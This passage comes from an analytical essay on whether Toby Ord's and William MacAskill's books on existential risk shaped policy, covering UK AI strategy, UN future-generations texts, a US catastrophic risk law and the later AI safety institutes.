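| An observatory to track progress in AI research | A "more precise and timely approach" to monitoring AI progress |
| More technical AI experts in government | An evaluation of technical expertise in government |
| A pool of computing power that safety researchers could use free | An evaluation of "the value of research infrastructure" |

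These matches make it more likely that ideas from Ord's circle reached the people drafting the strategy, but they don't show that the ideas came from *The Precipice*. The book contains the argument about unaligned AI but not the administrative details, which came from AI policy specialists at FHI and CSER. Some of these specialists helped to write *Future Proof*, and they could have spoken to officials directly.

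The commitments were modest. The Office for AI, a small government unit, was to coordinate assessments of long-term AI safety. The government promised to work with national security officials and researchers to understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". It also promised to set up teams within six months to watch for future dangers. The passage on long-term risk included no budget and set no limits on AI companies.

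Covid explains this sentence less easily than it explains the Lords inquiry. A pandemic gives officials a reason to prepare for the next one, and perhaps for other emergencies, but not to worry about AGI in particular. Before ChatGPT existed, someone had to make the case for worrying about AGI, and Ord and his colleagues were among the few people doing so in Whitehall.

### Ord at the United Nations

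Ord also took part directly in UN work. The *Human Development Report 2020*, which the UN Development Programme published nine months after *The Precipice*, includes a short essay by him on existential risks. This is firm evidence that UN staff wanted to hear from him. But the report was mainly about the pressure that people put on the natural world, the signed essay stated Ord's own views, and no government promised anything as a result.

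In September 2021 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, his proposals for reforming international cooperation. He called for an effort to identify the "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" that humanity faces. He also proposed a regular UN report on global risks, an emergency platform for responding to worldwide shocks, a special envoy for future generations and a summit on the future.

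The language resembles Ord's, and his biography in *Future Proof* had listed the UN among his clients three months earlier. The biography doesn't say which UN officials he advised or on what, so it can't establish that he influenced this text. The pandemic also gave the UN an obvious reason to be thinking about global emergencies in 2021. Member states had asked Guterres for the proposals during the pandemic's first year, in a September 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary.

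The summit took place in September 2024 and produced the Pact for the Future. The Pact warns in its opening lines of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". Ord would agree that people now cause most of the danger, but diplomats use "existential" more loosely than he does. For example, rising seas are an existential threat to a low-lying island state because they could end its existence as a country, though they need not endanger humanity's long-term potential.

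The pact has an attached Declaration on Future Generations, which defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist". Governments promised to take the interests of those people into account when making decisions. They noted the proposal for a special envoy but did not create the post themselves. Neither the pact nor the declaration is legally binding, and neither contains the treaty that Ord wanted.

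The UN was concerned with future generations long before either book was published. Its founders wrote in the 1945 Charter that they wanted to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". The Brundtland Commission included future people's needs in its definition of sustainable development in 1987, and UNESCO adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997. By 2013 a previous secretary-general had reported on the idea of a high commissioner to speak for them. What longtermists added to this tradition in the 2024 declaration was probably the attention to catastrophic and existential risks, and Ord's participation gives him a fair claim to a small share of the credit for that.

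### An American law

The United States made the strongest legal commitment. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of global catastrophes over the next 30 years and report to Congress. They must also plan how to look after the population during such a disaster, and test the plan in an exercise.

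The act lists hazards similar to those in *The Precipice*: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies. Any competent survey of the subject would produce much the same list, so the similarity doesn't show that the book influenced the act. Researchers had been using the term "global catastrophic risk" for years, notably in a 2008 collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

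The act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which is narrower than Ord's definition. Someone drafting directly from his book would probably have kept the broader meaning, though a legislator might have narrowed it for simplicity. So the link between the book and the act is only a loose resemblance.

In October 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published an assessment it had done for the Department of Homeland Security to meet the act's requirements. It covers AI alongside the five more familiar hazards. The act orders officials to study and plan, but leaves it to later Congresses to fund anything that would make a catastrophe less likely.

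### Little evidence for *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill's book came out in August 2022, too late to have affected most of these texts. Johnson's speech, the Lords report, the AI strategy and *Our Common Agenda* had already appeared, and the American bill was already before the Senate. The book could most plausibly have influenced the UN texts of 2024. The declaration's concern for people who do not yet exist resembles MacAskill's argument, but this is weak evidence of influence because the UN had proposed such a declaration a year before he published the book.

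Nothing like Ord's evidence to the Lords or his UN essay connects *What We Owe the Future* to an official decision. This is partly because the two men had different aims. Ord gave ministers a list of hazards and then a list of salaried jobs. MacAskill wrote mainly about values, and a civil servant who accepted all of his case for future generations would still have to work out what to do. His ideas may have reached officials through his academic papers, his colleagues or Ord, in which case the book would deserve little of the credit for his influence.

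### The pandemic, the advisers and ChatGPT

Covid probably did more than any book to interest governments in extreme risks. Opening the Lords debate in 2023, the committee's chairman, Lord Arbuthnot, recalled official advice that a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths in Britain. By then Covid had killed some 211,000 people there, more than 2,000 times the forecast (House of Lords, 2023). An error that large was enough to show the government that its planning had failed, without any argument from philosophers.

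The pandemic and Ord's work are partly connected explanations, though. A disaster makes officials look for proposals, and FHI, CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had proposals ready. Ord wrote in his evidence that the response to Covid gave the government "an excellent opportunity" for reform. The book helped by making him a well-known authority whom officials would want to consult. Without it, his colleagues would still have offered much of the same advice, but perhaps to fewer people.

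The biggest change in AI policy came later, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI systems. That is nearly 400 times the annual cost of the AI unit Ord had requested, although the taskforce's money also covered computing and research. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed existential threats with the heads of leading AI companies. In November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

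The arguments in *The Precipice* had been available to ministers for three years by then, and had produced one sentence and some promises to study the problem. Working products, and public warnings from the people who built them, led to far more spending within a few months. But once ministers were worried, they needed staff who already understood the dangers, and Ord's circle had helped to train the people they hired. Jade Leung, who co-wrote *Future Proof*, became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute that grew out of the taskforce.

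### What is left in 2026

The most substantial institution that remains is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It exists much more because of the events of 2023 than because of the 2021 strategy. The AI Council no longer exists, and the government has absorbed the Office for AI, which was supposed to coordinate the work on long-term risk, into a larger department. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and CSER continued after FHI closed.

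According to Hazards Forum (2026), the House of Lords appointed a new Committee on National Resilience in January 2026, to report by 30 November. Its remit includes gaps in the government's strategy and the way one disaster can set off others. The Lords committee that ran the 2021 inquiry had asked ministers to deal with both.

The American act provides for a new assessment every ten years, so the next is due in the early 2030s. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, as governments had promised in the digital agreement attached to the Pact for the Future. Governments are due to review the pact and the Declaration on Future Generations in 2028.
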